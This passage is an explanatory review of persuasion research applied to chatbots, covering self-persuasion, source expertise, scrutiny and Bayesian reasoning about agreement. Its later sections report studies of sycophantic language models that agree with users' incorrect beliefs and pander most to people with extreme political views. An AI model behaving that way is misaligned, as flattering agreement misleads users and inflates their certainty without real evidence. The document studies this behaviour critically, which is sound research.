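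Zhu and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Xu and Wegener as evidence that the benefit of producing one's own arguments diminishes as the arguments become harder to produce. This may be partly because people take the difficulty as a sign that there are few good arguments to find. In an experiment that Wanke (1997) describes, people listed either three or seven reasons for using public transport. Listing three felt easy and listing seven felt hard, and those who listed seven ended up less favourable to public transport, although they had more reasons in front of them.

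The same thing can happen to certainty. In *Are (some) reports of attitude strength context dependent?*, 60 students listed three or seven arguments for or against their own attitude to doctor-assisted suicide. Those who listed seven arguments against their attitude were more certain of it afterwards than those who listed three. So struggling to find many opposing arguments can make a person surer of their own view, even without a partner. The Saarland chatbot asked people to elaborate when they were vague and moved them on to further aspects of the topic, which may have pushed some of them past the easy arguments. But the essay was also demanding, and Zhu and colleagues do not report how hard each group found it to think of arguments.

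### When solitude makes views more extreme

Other research suggests that thinking alone often strengthens people's existing views instead of opening their minds. In the 1970s the psychologist Abraham Tesser found that people who spent a few minutes simply thinking about something they liked or disliked tended to feel more strongly about it afterwards. Hugo Mercier and Hélène Landemore later proposed that this happens because human reasoning evolved mainly for arguing with other people. With nobody there to object, someone reasoning alone can keep collecting support for what they already think.

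These findings are compatible with self-persuasion. A supporter of postal voting who thinks about the issue without being assigned a side will look mostly for reasons in its favour. If an instructor tells them to argue against it, they will look mostly for reasons against it. The assignment makes them more open to the opposing view, and working alone means no partner interferes with that effect.

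Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, compared thinking alone with thinking in conversation with an AI. The 1,173 Americans in their final sample each considered one of three policies: work requirements for Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes; live facial recognition by police in public places; or an end to federal funding for public broadcasters. Everyone read a short neutral introduction and gave their opinion. Then they spent seven minutes on one of three activities:

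- In the control group, people watched an unrelated video.
- In the "static" group, people reflected in writing on three questions: what they thought and why, what they knew and what they were only assuming, and how someone with a different view might reason.
- In the AI group, people discussed the same questions with a chatbot.

The chatbot had instructions to stay neutral, keep its answers to two or three sentences, and avoid praising or criticising the user's position. It could mention one opposing consideration where that helped, but not a series of objections, because these might make people defensive. Afterwards participants answered questions about their views and then discussed the policy in groups of three.

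Before the discussion, people in the static group held more extreme positions than people in the control group (d = 0.14, p = 0.041) and felt that they understood the policy less well (d = −0.20). In earlier research, by contrast, people who noticed gaps in their knowledge of a policy had become more moderate. Li and colleagues interpret the more extreme positions as support for the theory that solitary thinking can reinforce what people already believe.

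The AI group reported understanding the other side's reasons better than the static group did (d = 0.17, p = 0.017) and having more empathy for people on that side (d = 0.15, p = 0.033). The static group had spent seven minutes reflecting alone, including on a question about how opponents reason, but did not differ significantly on either measure from people who had just watched a video.

People also changed their answers more often after talking with the AI.

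| Change in opinion | AI | Static | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved at all on the seven-point scale by the end of the activity | 30.1% | 23.0% | 17.4% |
| Switched between for, neutral and against by the end of the activity | 13.8% | 7.4% | 6.4% |
| Average movement by the end of the activity | 0.42 points | 0.30 points | 0.24 points |
| Average movement by the end of the group discussion | 0.73 points | 0.76 points | 0.79 points |

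By the end of the discussion, the three groups had moved about equally far, so the chatbot mostly made people reconsider sooner. Li and colleagues also asked how certain people were of their positions, but do not list certainty among the things reflection changed.

The differences in how people felt before the discussion are small, and Li and colleagues treat them as exploratory. They compared three pairs of groups on six outcomes, and about one of those 18 comparisons would fall below p = 0.05 by chance alone. The result for extreme positions (p = 0.041) could easily be that one. The study's main finding is more reliable, because the researchers chose that comparison in advance and corrected for multiple tests. Groups whose members had talked with the AI had better discussions than groups in the control condition (d = 0.31) and the static condition (d = 0.27), according to a language model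 that rated, for example, how well people justified their claims.

No one in this experiment had to argue against their own view, so it cannot show what the Saarland essay writers gained from doing so. But it shows that talking with an AI can leave people more willing to reconsider than writing alone does. If the Saarland chatbot discouraged people from reconsidering, the cause must be something it did that this chatbot didn't. The obvious candidates are taking a side and rebutting what people said.

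Someone writing alone can take the place of an opponent, at least partly. PsyPost's *Imagining dialogue can boost critical thinking, study finds* (2017) describes research by the psychologist Julia Zavala in which examining an issue as a dialogue between two sides led people to reason more deeply.

### When the partner answers back

When the supporter of postal voting types the point about rejected signatures in their essay, they follow it with another thought of their own. If they type it in the chat, the AI gives a fluent reply, perhaps that many states let voters correct a signature problem before their ballot is thrown out.

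The interruption described earlier may also keep a person from finding more reasons against their own view. While the supporter thinks about correcting signatures, they may never remember the late ballots that were about to come to mind. People who would have found more reasons alone lose more from the interruption. Counting the distinct arguments in the essays and the chats would show whether this happened, but Zhu and colleagues do not report a count.

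The reply may also make the supporter's argument, which seemed sound when they typed it, look weak. If they struggle to respond, they may take the struggle as a sign that the case against postal voting is poor, much as people did when they had to find seven reasons. *When less is more and more is less*, by Walter and Cohen, examined the reverse case, in which difficulty arguing against a message makes the message more convincing. In two experiments, with 392 and 210 people, the outcome depended on how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. For those who enjoy it least, producing many objections made the message less convincing. At Saarland, the message people had to object to was a defence of their own opinion, so any difficulty would have favoured that opinion.

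Knowing that others share one's real opinion doesn't always prevent self-persuasion. In *Devil's advocate or advocate of oneself* (2001), people who argued against their own view persuaded themselves more when only a minority supposedly supported the position they argued for, which on a two-sided issue means that most people supposedly shared their real view. The number and nature of their arguments did not differ. A simple version of the Saarland explanation would predict the reverse, because it holds that any support for one's real opinion discourages reconsidering. But knowing that most people agree is different from hearing a partner answer each argument.

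The remaining possibility is that people may remember the chatbot's answers as ready-made refutations. In the early 1960s the psychologist William McGuire studied how to protect beliefs against persuasion. He compared the method to vaccination, which exposes the body to a weakened germ so that it can build defences. He used beliefs that hardly anyone had heard questioned, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. Some participants read arguments for the belief, while others read a few arguments against it, each followed by a refutation. Later everyone read a stronger attack on the belief. Those who had seen weak attacks refuted held on to it better than those who had read only supporting arguments. They resisted even when the later attack used arguments they hadn't seen before.

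McGuire thought that a belief nobody questions is vulnerable because its holder has had no practice in defending it and no reason to practise. A weak attack gives the holder a reason, and a refutation of that attack shows how to defend the belief.

The Saarland chat had a similar structure. A participant with no special knowledge attacked their own opinion, and a chatbot refuted each attack. This may have inoculated participants against the arguments they were supposed to take seriously. That is an inference, since Zhu and colleagues do not mention inoculation. The comparison is also imperfect, because McGuire's participants had rarely heard anyone attack toothbrushing, while supporters of postal voting regularly hear attacks on it and may already have their defences. Moreover, inoculation concerns resistance to later attacks, and the Saarland participants never faced a later attack on the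 same topic. Researchers could test the idea by showing people a strong case against postal voting two weeks later. If the chat had inoculated them, those who had argued against the chatbot should resist this case better than those who had written the essay.

Evidence from debating tournaments suggests that rebuttals weaken self-persuasion less than one might expect. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions. The organisers assigned sides at random and gave the debaters 15 minutes to prepare. Before anyone had spoken, the debaters were already more inclined to believe factual claims that helped their side. They also rated their side's chances more highly in the debates in other rooms, which their own skill could not affect. Each effect was about a quarter of a standard deviation.

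The debaters then argued with skilled opponents for an hour. Afterward they could name more arguments for the other side than before, which suggests they had listened. Yet the gap between the two sides' beliefs hardly changed. It narrowed slightly for factual claims and widened slightly for confidence, and Schwardmann and colleagues say they cannot rule out modest changes either way.

Timing may explain why a quarter of an hour with a chatbot could undo self-persuasion when an hour of expert rebuttal does not. The debaters had 15 minutes to build a case with a teammate before they met any opposition, and by then they had already persuaded themselves. The Saarland chatbot opened with a provocative defence of the participant's real opinion and replied immediately to the first argument. A rebuttal may be able to stop self-persuasion from starting even if it can't reverse it. The debaters also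 badly wanted to win, and many of them must have been arguing for a side they already agreed with.

The listeners in the classic laboratory experiments resisted even less. In Festinger and Carlsmith's study, the woman the students had to convince objected once, saying a friend had found the experiment boring, and then agreed with everything they told her. The research that established self-persuasion therefore provides little evidence about arguing with a partner who has an answer to every point.

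### Forgetting the answers

Zhu and colleagues use the sleeper effect, a concept from persuasion research, to explain the delayed rise in trait empathy. A persuasive message usually has its greatest effect right away, but sometimes it becomes more persuasive over time.

Suppose someone reads a good article against postal voting, then dismisses it after learning that a lobbyist wrote it. Some weeks later they remember the arguments but no longer connect them with the lobbyist, and their opinion begins to shift. Psychologists call the fact about the lobbyist a discounting cue, because it gives the reader a reason to discount the message. A 2004 meta-analysis by Kumkale and Albarracín found that persuasion grew over time when both the arguments and the cue had made a strong impression at first, and that it grew more when people learned the cue after reading the message.

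In the Saarland version, the message is the participant's own case against their opinion, and the discounting cue is the chatbot's eloquent replies. At first, the replies keep the participant's opinion from changing. Over the following days, the participant forgets the replies faster than their own arguments and is left with an unanswered case against postal voting. The order fits the meta-analysis, since each reply came after the argument it discounted.

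There is good evidence for one step in this account, that people tend to remember material better when they produce it themselves than when they read it. *Theories of the generation effect and the impact of generation constraint* (McCurdy, Viechtbauer and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 310 experiments on this effect. Participants in these experiments typically complete or read single words, which differs from arguing about election law, but the general finding is well established.

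Forgetting an argument may not end its influence. Greenwald (1968), in *Cognitive Learning, Cognitive Response to Persuasion, and Attitude Change*, challenged the common assumption that a message persuades people to the extent that they learn and remember its content. He argued that the lasting influence comes from people's own reactions to the message. A supporter of postal voting who reads the chatbot's reply and thinks "yes, that's why I believe this" has produced that thought themselves, and may remember it as well as anything they typed, long after forgetting the reply.

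The chatbot's replies are also an unusual discounting cue. Learning that a lobbyist wrote an article gives a reason to distrust it but no argument about voting, whereas the chatbot's replies were arguments about the topic. In that respect they look more like McGuire's refutations. If they work as a discounting cue, their effect should fade while that of the participant's own case lasts, and the supporter should drift away from postal voting over the next two weeks. If they work as refutations, the supporter should be inoculated and keep their view. Asking about postal voting again would test this, but the second session turned to a new topic, and Zhu and colleagues report no delayed change of stance on the first one.

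Zhu and colleagues report a small rise in trait empathy (p = 0.029), whereas the sleeper effect concerns opinions on the topic of a message. They tested for change over four intervals for each side of the argument, including within each session and over the whole study. If those eight tests were independent and nothing had really changed, there would be about a one-in-three chance of at least one p-value below 0.05.

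The comparison with essay writers adds very little. It was also significant (p = 0.031), but it rests on only ten of them. The published figures imply that about 165 people returned after arguing the other side with the chatbot. With groups of that size, the standard error of the difference is

√(1/10 + 1/165) ≈ 0.33

A p-value of 0.031 corresponds to about 2.16 standard errors, so the two groups' changes must have differed by roughly 0.7 standard deviations. The chatbot users' scores rose by only 0.17 standard deviations. Unless the essay writers' scores varied much less than everyone else's, most of the gap must have come from a fall of about half a standard deviation among the ten essay writers. The sleeper account gives no reason to expect such a fall. If people who argue against themselves keep thinking about their own arguments, the essay writers should have kept benefiting too, since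 they had no replies to forget.

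## How an expert's support affects scrutiny and certainty

The chatbot's replies can reassure a supporter of postal voting only if the supporter believes them. According to the Saarland explanation, people believed them partly because the chatbot seemed to know its subject. An expert's support could lower scrutiny, the effort a person puts into checking a message's arguments. It could also make people more certain of their view, though some evidence suggests that less scrutiny can leave a view weaker than more scrutiny would.

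### When expertise replaces checking

In 1981 the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo proposed the elaboration likelihood model, in which "elaboration" means thinking about the content of a message. Petty and Briñol recount in *Psychological Processes Underlying Persuasion* that an earlier theory treated persuasion as unlikely when people weren't thinking about the message, although many studies had found that it happened. According to the model, people who think hard about a message accept it if the arguments convince them, while people who think little about it may accept it for a simpler reason, such as the speaker's job title. How much they think depends on whether they care about the issue and have the time and knowledge to judge the arguments.

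The other main theory is the heuristic-systematic model. In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing and the Use of Source Versus Message*, Chaiken (1980) distinguished systematic processing, in which people work through the arguments, from heuristic processing, in which they apply a simple rule, such as that experts are usually right. Applying the rule saves effort but leads to more mistakes. Chaiken therefore expected people to rely on the rule when little depends on their opinion, and to check the arguments when they expect to discuss or defend that opinion.

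To test the theory, Chaiken told students that they would come back to discuss either sleep habits or the university calendar. Each student read an interview in which an administrator praised or insulted undergraduates, then gave two or six arguments on one of these topics. Students who expected to discuss that topic moved further toward the administrator's position when they read six arguments than when they read two, and the administrator's likability made no difference. Students who expected to discuss the other topic were persuaded more by the likable administrator, regardless of how many arguments they read.

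Petty, Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman found a similar pattern for expertise in 1981. Students heard a proposal to require all final-year students to pass a comprehensive exam. The researchers attributed it either to a national commission on higher education or to a high-school class. Students who thought their own university might introduce the exam the next year responded mainly to the quality of the arguments, while those who thought it was ten years away responded mainly to the source.

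Expertise also has uneven effects beyond the topics most often studied in laboratories. *The effect of source expertise on the persuasiveness and sharing of health information on social media*, a 2026 review, pooled 16 results and found that an expert source made health claims slightly more persuasive (g = 0.20, 95 percent confidence interval 0.009 to 0.387; g is a measure of effect size similar to Cohen's d). The results differed between studies by much more than chance would explain, and the true effects had a standard deviation of about 0.36. If the true effects follow a bell curve, an expert would persuade people less than a non-expert in nearly three out of ten settings like these.

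Under either theory, expertise should have mattered fairly little at Saarland. Participants had to answer the chatbot's arguments, and some could win money by answering them well, so they had reason to pay attention to them. But they were also busy composing objections, and may have had little attention left for checking the arguments. Someone with no time to think through a claim about signature checks may accept it because the chatbot seems knowledgeable. Even people who read carefully may infer from good arguments that the source is an expert, and then give its conclusion extra weight.

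### When the expert is on your side

Chaiken deliberately chose positions that students tended to reject, whereas the Saarland explanation is about messages that people already agree with. *Source Expertise and Persuasion* (Clark, Wegener and colleagues, 2012) proposed that expertise has opposite effects on scrutiny in these two situations. This work is the closest laboratory basis for the Saarland explanation.

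Researchers usually measure scrutiny by giving some people strong arguments and others weak ones, and comparing their ratings. In an invented example, one source's readers rate a proposal 5.5 out of 7 after strong arguments and 3.5 after weak ones, so they must have noticed the difference in quality. If another source's readers give ratings of 4.6 and 4.4, they were probably paying little attention to the arguments.

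Clark and colleagues reasoned that people look at a message more closely when they expect it to undermine their view. They might expect this from an expert opponent, who is likely to have a strong case against the view, or from an ally who knows little about the subject and may defend the view badly.

| Source | Message opposes the reader's view | Message supports the reader's view |
|---|---|---|
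| Expert | more scrutiny, because the reader expects strong opposition | less scrutiny, because the reader expects adequate support |
| Non-expert | less scrutiny, because the reader expects weak opposition | more scrutiny, because the reader expects inadequate support |

Two studies gave results consistent with these predictions. Changing the source's expertise changed how strong people expected the opposition or support to be, and these expectations accounted for the differences in scrutiny.

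The same idea could explain both sides of the Saarland results. A supporter of postal voting who argues for it against a knowledgeable opponent would read the replies carefully and find some of the arguments persuasive if they are good. Zhu and colleagues found that people who argued their own side softened on the topic they had discussed but did not change their positions on three other issues, as one would expect if particular arguments had persuaded them. If the chatbot defends postal voting instead, the supporter would expect it to argue competently and see less need to check its arguments.

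An important difference, though, is that Clark and colleagues compared experts with non-experts, whereas the Saarland finding compares a chatbot with no partner. The Saarland participants also had instructions to attack the agreeable message, which a reader could otherwise leave unexamined. Someone told to find fault with a defence of postal voting has to look for flaws in it, however competent they expect it to be. And a person can reconsider their view without checking the message, for example by skimming the chatbot's reply while continuing to think about the late ballots they remembered.

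Other traits of a source may have similarly mixed effects. The dissertation *Source entitativity and the processing of persuasive messages* proposes that a group's apparent ability to carry out the policy it recommends also changes scrutiny in opposite directions for agreeable and disagreeable messages. Seeming knowledgeable can also increase scrutiny. In *Persuasion by Causal Arguments*, Tobin and Raymundo (2009) found that people read causal arguments more carefully, and distinguished better between strong and weak ones, when the source seemed good at working out causes.

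How closely people examine a message depends on how trustworthy the source seems, as well as how knowledgeable. *Individual Versus Group Interest Violation* (Petty, Fleming and colleagues, 2002) discusses earlier findings that people examine a message less when its source takes an unexpected position, because the source then seems more trustworthy and accurate. The paper's own results suggest that this happens only when the position goes against the source's personal interest, as it would if a lobbyist for the postal service argued against postal voting. A chatbot has no obvious personal interest in how people vote, although users may still suspect it of bias.

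### Confidence in one's own thoughts

An expert can also change how much people who are thinking hard about a message trust their own thoughts about it. Psychologists call this trust "thought confidence". It differs from attitude certainty, because a person can be sure that one objection to postal voting is sound and still be unsure about postal voting as a whole.

Tormala, Briñol and Petty showed in 2007 that the effect of a source's credibility depends on when people learn about it. Learning about it before reading a message influenced which thoughts the message prompted, while learning about it afterwards changed how confident people were in the thoughts they already had.

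Suppose the supporter of postal voting reads the chatbot's reply about signatures and thinks, "That deals with the problem." They may trust this thought more if they then learn that the chatbot is a specialist system trained on election research, and less if they learn that it often gets facts wrong. If they had known either fact before reading the reply, they might have had different thoughts, perhaps doubting whether the states really let voters correct their signatures.

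A source's credibility can therefore reduce persuasion. In 2006 the same three researchers found that when arguments were weak, people were less persuaded if they learned afterwards that the source was credible. They had thought of objections while reading, and the source's credibility made them more confident in those objections. A chatbot that seems expert but defends postal voting badly might likewise make a careful supporter doubt the policy more.

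Nobody told the Saarland participants that their chatbot was an expert, so they had to form an impression from its replies. They already had an impression from one reply when they read the next, so both effects could occur in a single conversation. The supporter might be more confident in their agreement with the reply about signatures because it seemed well informed, and then read the reply about late ballots more favourably.

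Later research suggests that thought confidence also depends on whether the source agrees with the reader. People who read a message they agree with may want to confirm their view, and a credible source helps them do so. If they disagree with the message, they may want to dismiss it, which they can do more confidently when the source lacks credibility. An expert-seeming chatbot could therefore make people who already agree with it more certain. But this effect occurs mainly when people think a lot about the message, so it is hard to reconcile with the idea that they accept the message without checking it.

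### Arguing against an expert

People who successfully counterargue, or produce objections to a message while receiving it, can take their success as a sign that their view is sound, as in the experiment described earlier in which Tormala and Petty labelled the same message strong or weak. In two further experiments, they varied the source of a message that opposed people's views. People who counterargued became more certain of their original attitude when the source was an expert, but not when it had little expertise. In the second experiment, the attitudes of those who had resisted an expert also matched their intended behaviour more closely. The effect appeared only among people who were thinking carefully about the message, and it didn't require an instruction to counterargue.

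Resisting an argument makes people more certain of their view only if they believe they resisted it well. Tormala, Joshua Clarkson and Petty found in 2006 that people who thought they had resisted a message poorly became less certain of their attitude, even though the message hadn't changed it. A chatbot with an answer to everything could easily make people think they had resisted poorly. This may help explain why the Saarland participants who argued their own side softened on average, instead of becoming surer, after objecting to an eloquent opponent for a quarter of an hour. Some participants may also have become more certain while others gave ground, and an average of their positions would show only the softening.

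*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), a smaller study, also found that people changed their opinions more often when chatbots opposed them. Its 83 participants discussed a topic with chatbots that always disagreed with them, always agreed or took a balanced approach. In the disagreement group, 59 percent changed their opinion, compared with 31 percent in the balanced group and 33 percent in the agreement group. The difference between the disagreement and balanced groups was statistically significant, but the difference between the disagreement and agreement groups narrowly missed the usual threshold (p was about 0.06, calculated from the published counts). The figures don't measure how certain people were.

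Counterarguing should have the opposite effect on the Saarland participants who argued against their own opinion. Feeling that they had lost would be reassuring. If a supporter of postal voting felt they had beaten a knowledgeable defender of it, they would have reason to doubt their own view. No one has tested this reversal, but a simple first step would be to ask participants who they thought had won. If apparent expertise works as it does in Tormala and Petty's experiments, beating a chatbot that seems expert should reduce people's certainty more than beating one that doesn't.

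### When an expert ally persuades less

In 1978 Brian Sternthal, Ruby Dholakia and Clark Leavitt reported results that complicate the idea that an expert ally strengthens a view. They presented an argument for a government consumer protection agency and described its source as either highly or moderately credible. Among people who already favoured the proposal, the moderately credible source was more persuasive.

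They explained this by the thoughts that people produced. People who hear a less qualified speaker argue for a position they already hold may feel a need to help, and think of further arguments for it. They feel less need to help a highly credible speaker, so they produce fewer supporting thoughts and end up less favourable to the position than if the speaker had been less qualified. For people who start out opposed, a highly credible source is more persuasive because it discourages them from producing objections.

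This fits well with Clark and colleagues' finding that people scrutinise a non-expert ally more. In both cases, an expert ally lets people think less for themselves. A supporter of postal voting who leaves the argument to a capable chatbot may never notice a flaw in the case for it, but may also never think of a new reason to favour it. Their view could stay exactly as strong as before yet be examined less than it would have been in an essay, which is all the Saarland explanation requires.

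Sternthal and colleagues' result also suggests that a less impressive chatbot wouldn't necessarily make the supporter doubt their view more. If the chatbot defended postal voting clumsily, the supporter might silently improve its arguments, even while typing objections to them, and so reinforce their original view. It is unknown whether people do this during an exercise that tells them to argue the opposite, since Sternthal and colleagues' participants were free to think what they liked.

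### Which steps researchers have tested with AI

Applied to a chatbot, the explanation is that fluent, detailed answers make it seem knowledgeable, so people check its claims less and don't examine the opinion it supports.

*Watching AI Think* (2026) provides direct evidence that presentation can make a chatbot seem competent. Participants brought personal problems to chatbots that displayed what looked like their thinking. When the displayed thinking emphasised expertise, participants described the chatbot as "trustworthy", "competent" and "logical", and some said they were willing to follow its suggestions for that reason. Others felt dismissed by its lack of empathy and were less willing to follow them. The displayed thinking also led some participants to expect more sophisticated advice than they received.

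In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants agreed with a chatbot's answer less often when they thought the question was too difficult for it. This judgment predicted agreement better than whether the answer was correct. But the study measured the judgment rather than varying it, so participants may have called a question too difficult because the answer looked wrong. They also agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot had a warm manner, which suggests that something other than apparent knowledge can reassure people.

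In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) varied the detail and confidence of AI answers. Their 304 US participants each judged 12 factual claims and 12 opinions taken from an online debating forum. They used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how likely a claim was to be true or how much they agreed with an opinion. They could not leave the slider at 50, so everyone had to take a side. They then read an AI answer and could move the slider again.

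A brief answer contained one source and one key fact. A detailed answer contained at least two of each, plus at least two statistics. The researchers wrote each kind of answer in three tones: a hedged tone with phrases such as "I'm not sure", an assertive tone with words such as "undoubtedly", and the plain tone the language model used by default. The AI was always right about factual claims, though participants didn't know this. It supported the participant's view half the time when the question was a matter of opinion.

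Detail made people more likely to switch sides, raising the odds of a switch (the chance of switching divided by the chance of not switching) about 2.4 times. It also moved their answers further toward the AI's position. The results for tone were less straightforward:

| Tone of the AI answer | Average movement toward the AI's position | Influence that participants reported (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
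| Hedged | 10.6 points | 56.7 |
| Plain | 15.6 points | 63.1 |
| Assertive | 13.2 points | 61.9 |

The plain tone also roughly doubled the odds of a switch compared with the hedged one, while the assertive tone had no significant effect. So a chatbot can be persuasive without sounding assertive, and its ordinary tone may be the most effective. People shifted their views less on opinions than on facts, and less when they held their initial belief strongly. Both findings are reasons to be cautious about applying the results to long-held political views.

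The AI supported the participant's initial position in about 57 percent of trials. In 28.7 percent of all responses, the AI supported that position and the participant then held it more strongly, so support was followed by a stronger belief roughly half the time. No group moved the slider a second time without seeing an AI answer, so some of this strengthening might have occurred anyway. For opinions, the slider recorded agreement rather than certainty.

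Wu and colleagues measured changes in belief, not how carefully people checked the answers. The effect of detail doesn't show that people checked less, because the detailed answers contained more evidence, which should also persuade a careful reader. Tone is a better test of apparent knowledge, since the researchers changed it while keeping the content the same. Even so, readers have a sensible reason to discount an answer worded as uncertain.

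Evidence on agreement and certainty comes mainly from studies of advice. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a paper on using AI for self-diagnosis, cites an earlier study in which advice raised people's certainty more when it agreed with their initial judgment. People who heeded the advice used it similarly whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or from their peers. Becoming more certain when an adviser agrees can be reasonable if the adviser's judgment is independent and reliable, so the increase in certainty doesn't show that anyone stopped thinking.

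There is much less evidence that AI lowers scrutiny of political or other contested views. *Search or Chat?* (2026) compared people who learned about debated topics with a chatbot and people who used a search engine. The two groups did not differ significantly in critical reasoning (p = 0.77), and their average certainty was nearly identical (4.37 and 4.36). However, the researchers did not set the chatbot to support each person's opinion.

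None of these AI studies measures how closely people scrutinise the arguments of an AI that both seems expert and supports their own view. Researchers could test this by having a chatbot defend participants' real opinions with strong arguments for some and weak ones for others, as psychologists have long done with written messages. If the Saarland explanation is right about apparent knowledge, people who believe they are talking to a specialist system should be less likely to notice a poor defence of postal voting.

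## When a partner's agreement is evidence and when it is not

It can be reasonable to become surer of a view because a knowledgeable partner shares it. Suppose our supporter of postal voting believes that it raises turnout, then learns that an election researcher who has studied the question, and doesn't know what the supporter thinks, believes the same. The supporter now has a better reason for the belief. How much better depends on how likely the researcher would have been to agree if the belief were false.

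Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after agreement = odds before × (chance of agreement if the claim is true / chance of agreement if it is false)

If the supporter is 70 percent confident in a claim, the odds that it is true are 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.33. A researcher who is right 80 percent of the time on such questions will agree with 80 percent of true claims and 20 percent of false ones. Agreement is therefore four times as likely when the claim is true, so it multiplies the odds by 4, to about 9.33, and the supporter should now be about 90 percent confident.

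Another source might agree automatically three times in four and otherwise judge independently, with the researcher's 80 percent accuracy. It would agree with a true claim 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 95 percent of the time, and with a false one 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 80 percent of the time. The ratio of these rates is only about 1.19, so its agreement would justify about 73 percent confidence.

This source's disagreement is as informative as the researcher's, because it disagrees only when it judges independently. It disagrees with 5 percent of true claims and 20 percent of false ones, while the researcher disagrees with 20 percent and 80 percent, so the ratio is one to four for both. Disagreement from either should lower the supporter's confidence to about 37 percent. But the supporter can expect the researcher to disagree nearly four times in ten, and this source less than once in ten.

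Greater knowledge would make such a source's agreement only slightly better evidence. Even if the source were right every time it judged independently, it would still agree with three quarters of false claims, and its agreement would justify only about 76 percent confidence. The Saarland explanation emphasises how knowledgeable the chatbot seemed, but for a source like this one, it matters much more whether it would have disagreed if the claim were false.

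### A chatbot with an assigned side

In Zhu and colleagues' study, the task determined which side the chatbot argued. A supporter of postal voting who had to argue against it always faced a chatbot that defended it. The chance that the chatbot would agree with the supporter's real view was 100 percent whether the policy was good or bad. The ratio of the two chances is therefore 1, and the side the chatbot took gave the supporter no reason to become surer.

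The chatbot played an acquaintance sharing an opinion at a party. The software had assigned that opinion, but some participants may have taken it for the model's own judgment. Researchers could test this in a further experiment by telling some people about the assignment before the chat. If those people reconsidered their views more than people who weren't told, the second group had probably treated the chatbot's opinion as evidence.

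The chatbot's arguments could still be informative, since an advocate with an assigned side can point out something true. If many states let voters correct a signature problem, that is a reason to worry less about rejected ballots. But the supporter should also ask whether the chatbot could have argued just as well for a false claim. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it can find a convincing argument for 90 percent of true claims and 60 percent of false ones. A convincing argument should then raise the supporter's confidence from 70 percent to about 78 percent. As a model gets better at defending any claim, true or false, those two figures move closer together and a convincing argument becomes weaker evidence.

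The two sides were also unevenly matched. A language model argued for postal voting, while an amateur who didn't believe the case against it had about 15 minutes to argue that side. Anyone who judged the issue by the quality of the arguments would have moved toward the chatbot's side, whichever side that was. This alone could explain why people moved further from their own opinions when the chatbot opposed them than when it supported them.

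### Why a chatbot's agreement is rarely independent

Outside an experiment, nobody assigns the chatbot a side, but what the user says still influences its answer. In 2025, Wang and colleagues tested seven families of language models with remarks such as "I believe the answer is X". According to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, by Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths, the models agreed with incorrect beliefs 63.7 percent of the time on average. If such a model agreed with every correct belief, it would agree with correct beliefs about 1.57 times (1 / 0.637) as often as with incorrect ones. Even then, its agreement could raise someone's confidence from 70 percent to 79 percent at most.

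A chatbot's tendency to agree may be strongest where an independent opinion would be most useful. *AI Pandering*, a study of political conversations with ChatGPT, found that the chatbot quickly began to pander and did so most to personas with extreme views.

Even a chatbot told to disagree may not keep disagreeing. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues measured how far people and a chatbot each changed position during an argument. They gave each of 266 US adults one of 50 controversial topics and told GPT-4o to take the opposite side from the participant. One group debated a standard chatbot for at least ten minutes. Another debated a personalised version that was given their background, initial opinion and reasons for it. A control group read an opposing statement and could search the web. Afterwards the researchers gave the model the transcript and asked it to rate its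 agreement with the topic statement, as the participants had done.

| Group | Average change in people's ratings (five-point scale) | Average change in the model's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Read a statement | 0.75 | none |
| Standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Personalised chatbot | 0.93 | 1.48 |

People who debated either chatbot did not change their ratings significantly more than people who read a statement. On average, the model ended closer to neutral but did not cross to the participant's side. In the standard group, the gap between person and model fell from 3.5 points to 1.7. In 89 of the 166 conversations across both chatbot groups, the gap narrowed mainly because the model moved, while in 36 it narrowed mainly because the person moved.

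The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers instructed the model to start near one end of the scale, which left it little room to move except toward the participant. The model may also have been responding to good arguments, as an open-minded partner should. Researchers could distinguish this from accommodation by giving the model the same arguments from users who claim to hold the opposite opinion. The personalised chatbot moved more, which hints at accommodation, but it had also seen the participant's written reasons, and the difference between the two versions could be due to chance (p is about 0.10, calculated from the published averages).

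Whatever the cause, a partner's concession after ten minutes of sincere argument is weaker evidence than the same opinion from someone who hasn't heard the user's view. At Saarland, people argued against their real opinions, so a chatbot that drifted toward their arguments would have become less supportive of those opinions.

### Examples chosen to fit the user's guess

Several researchers have mathematically modelled how relying on a source like this affects people. Their predictions for novices depend on whether the person is new to chatbots, and so may not expect them to favor the user's view, or new to the topic, and so has little knowledge to check the answer against.

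Batista and Griffiths assume a user who reasons perfectly but is wrong about where the chatbot's examples come from. After seeing some evidence, the user forms a hypothesis and tells it to the chatbot. An unbiased chatbot ignores the hypothesis and draws its next example from the real world, so the user approaches the truth over many rounds. A sycophantic chatbot draws an example that would be typical if the hypothesis were true, and the user applies Bayes' rule as if the example were independent evidence.

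The result is

E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

where h is any hypothesis, d₀ is the original evidence, d₁ is the chatbot's example, and E is the average over the hypotheses the user might name and the examples the chatbot might draw. On average, then, the user's belief stays where it was. The chatbot's examples turn up exactly as often as the user already expected, so they carry no news about the world.

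Individual users nevertheless become more certain, because each example tends to support the hypothesis the user has just named, which makes the user more likely to name it again. Suppose many people each give a claim a 70 percent chance of being true. Their average estimate has to stay at 70 percent, but each person eventually becomes nearly certain, about 70 percent of them that the claim is true and 30 percent that it is false, whatever the facts are.

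Batista and Griffiths tested the idea with the number puzzle described earlier, which the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Each of 557 participants saw the sequence 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind it and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then saw a new sequence and answered again, for three rounds. The true rule was that all three numbers are even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "even numbers that go up by two". The sequence 8-10-12 fits both rules, so people need to see a sequence like 2-8-14, which fits only the true rule, to learn that their guess is wrong.

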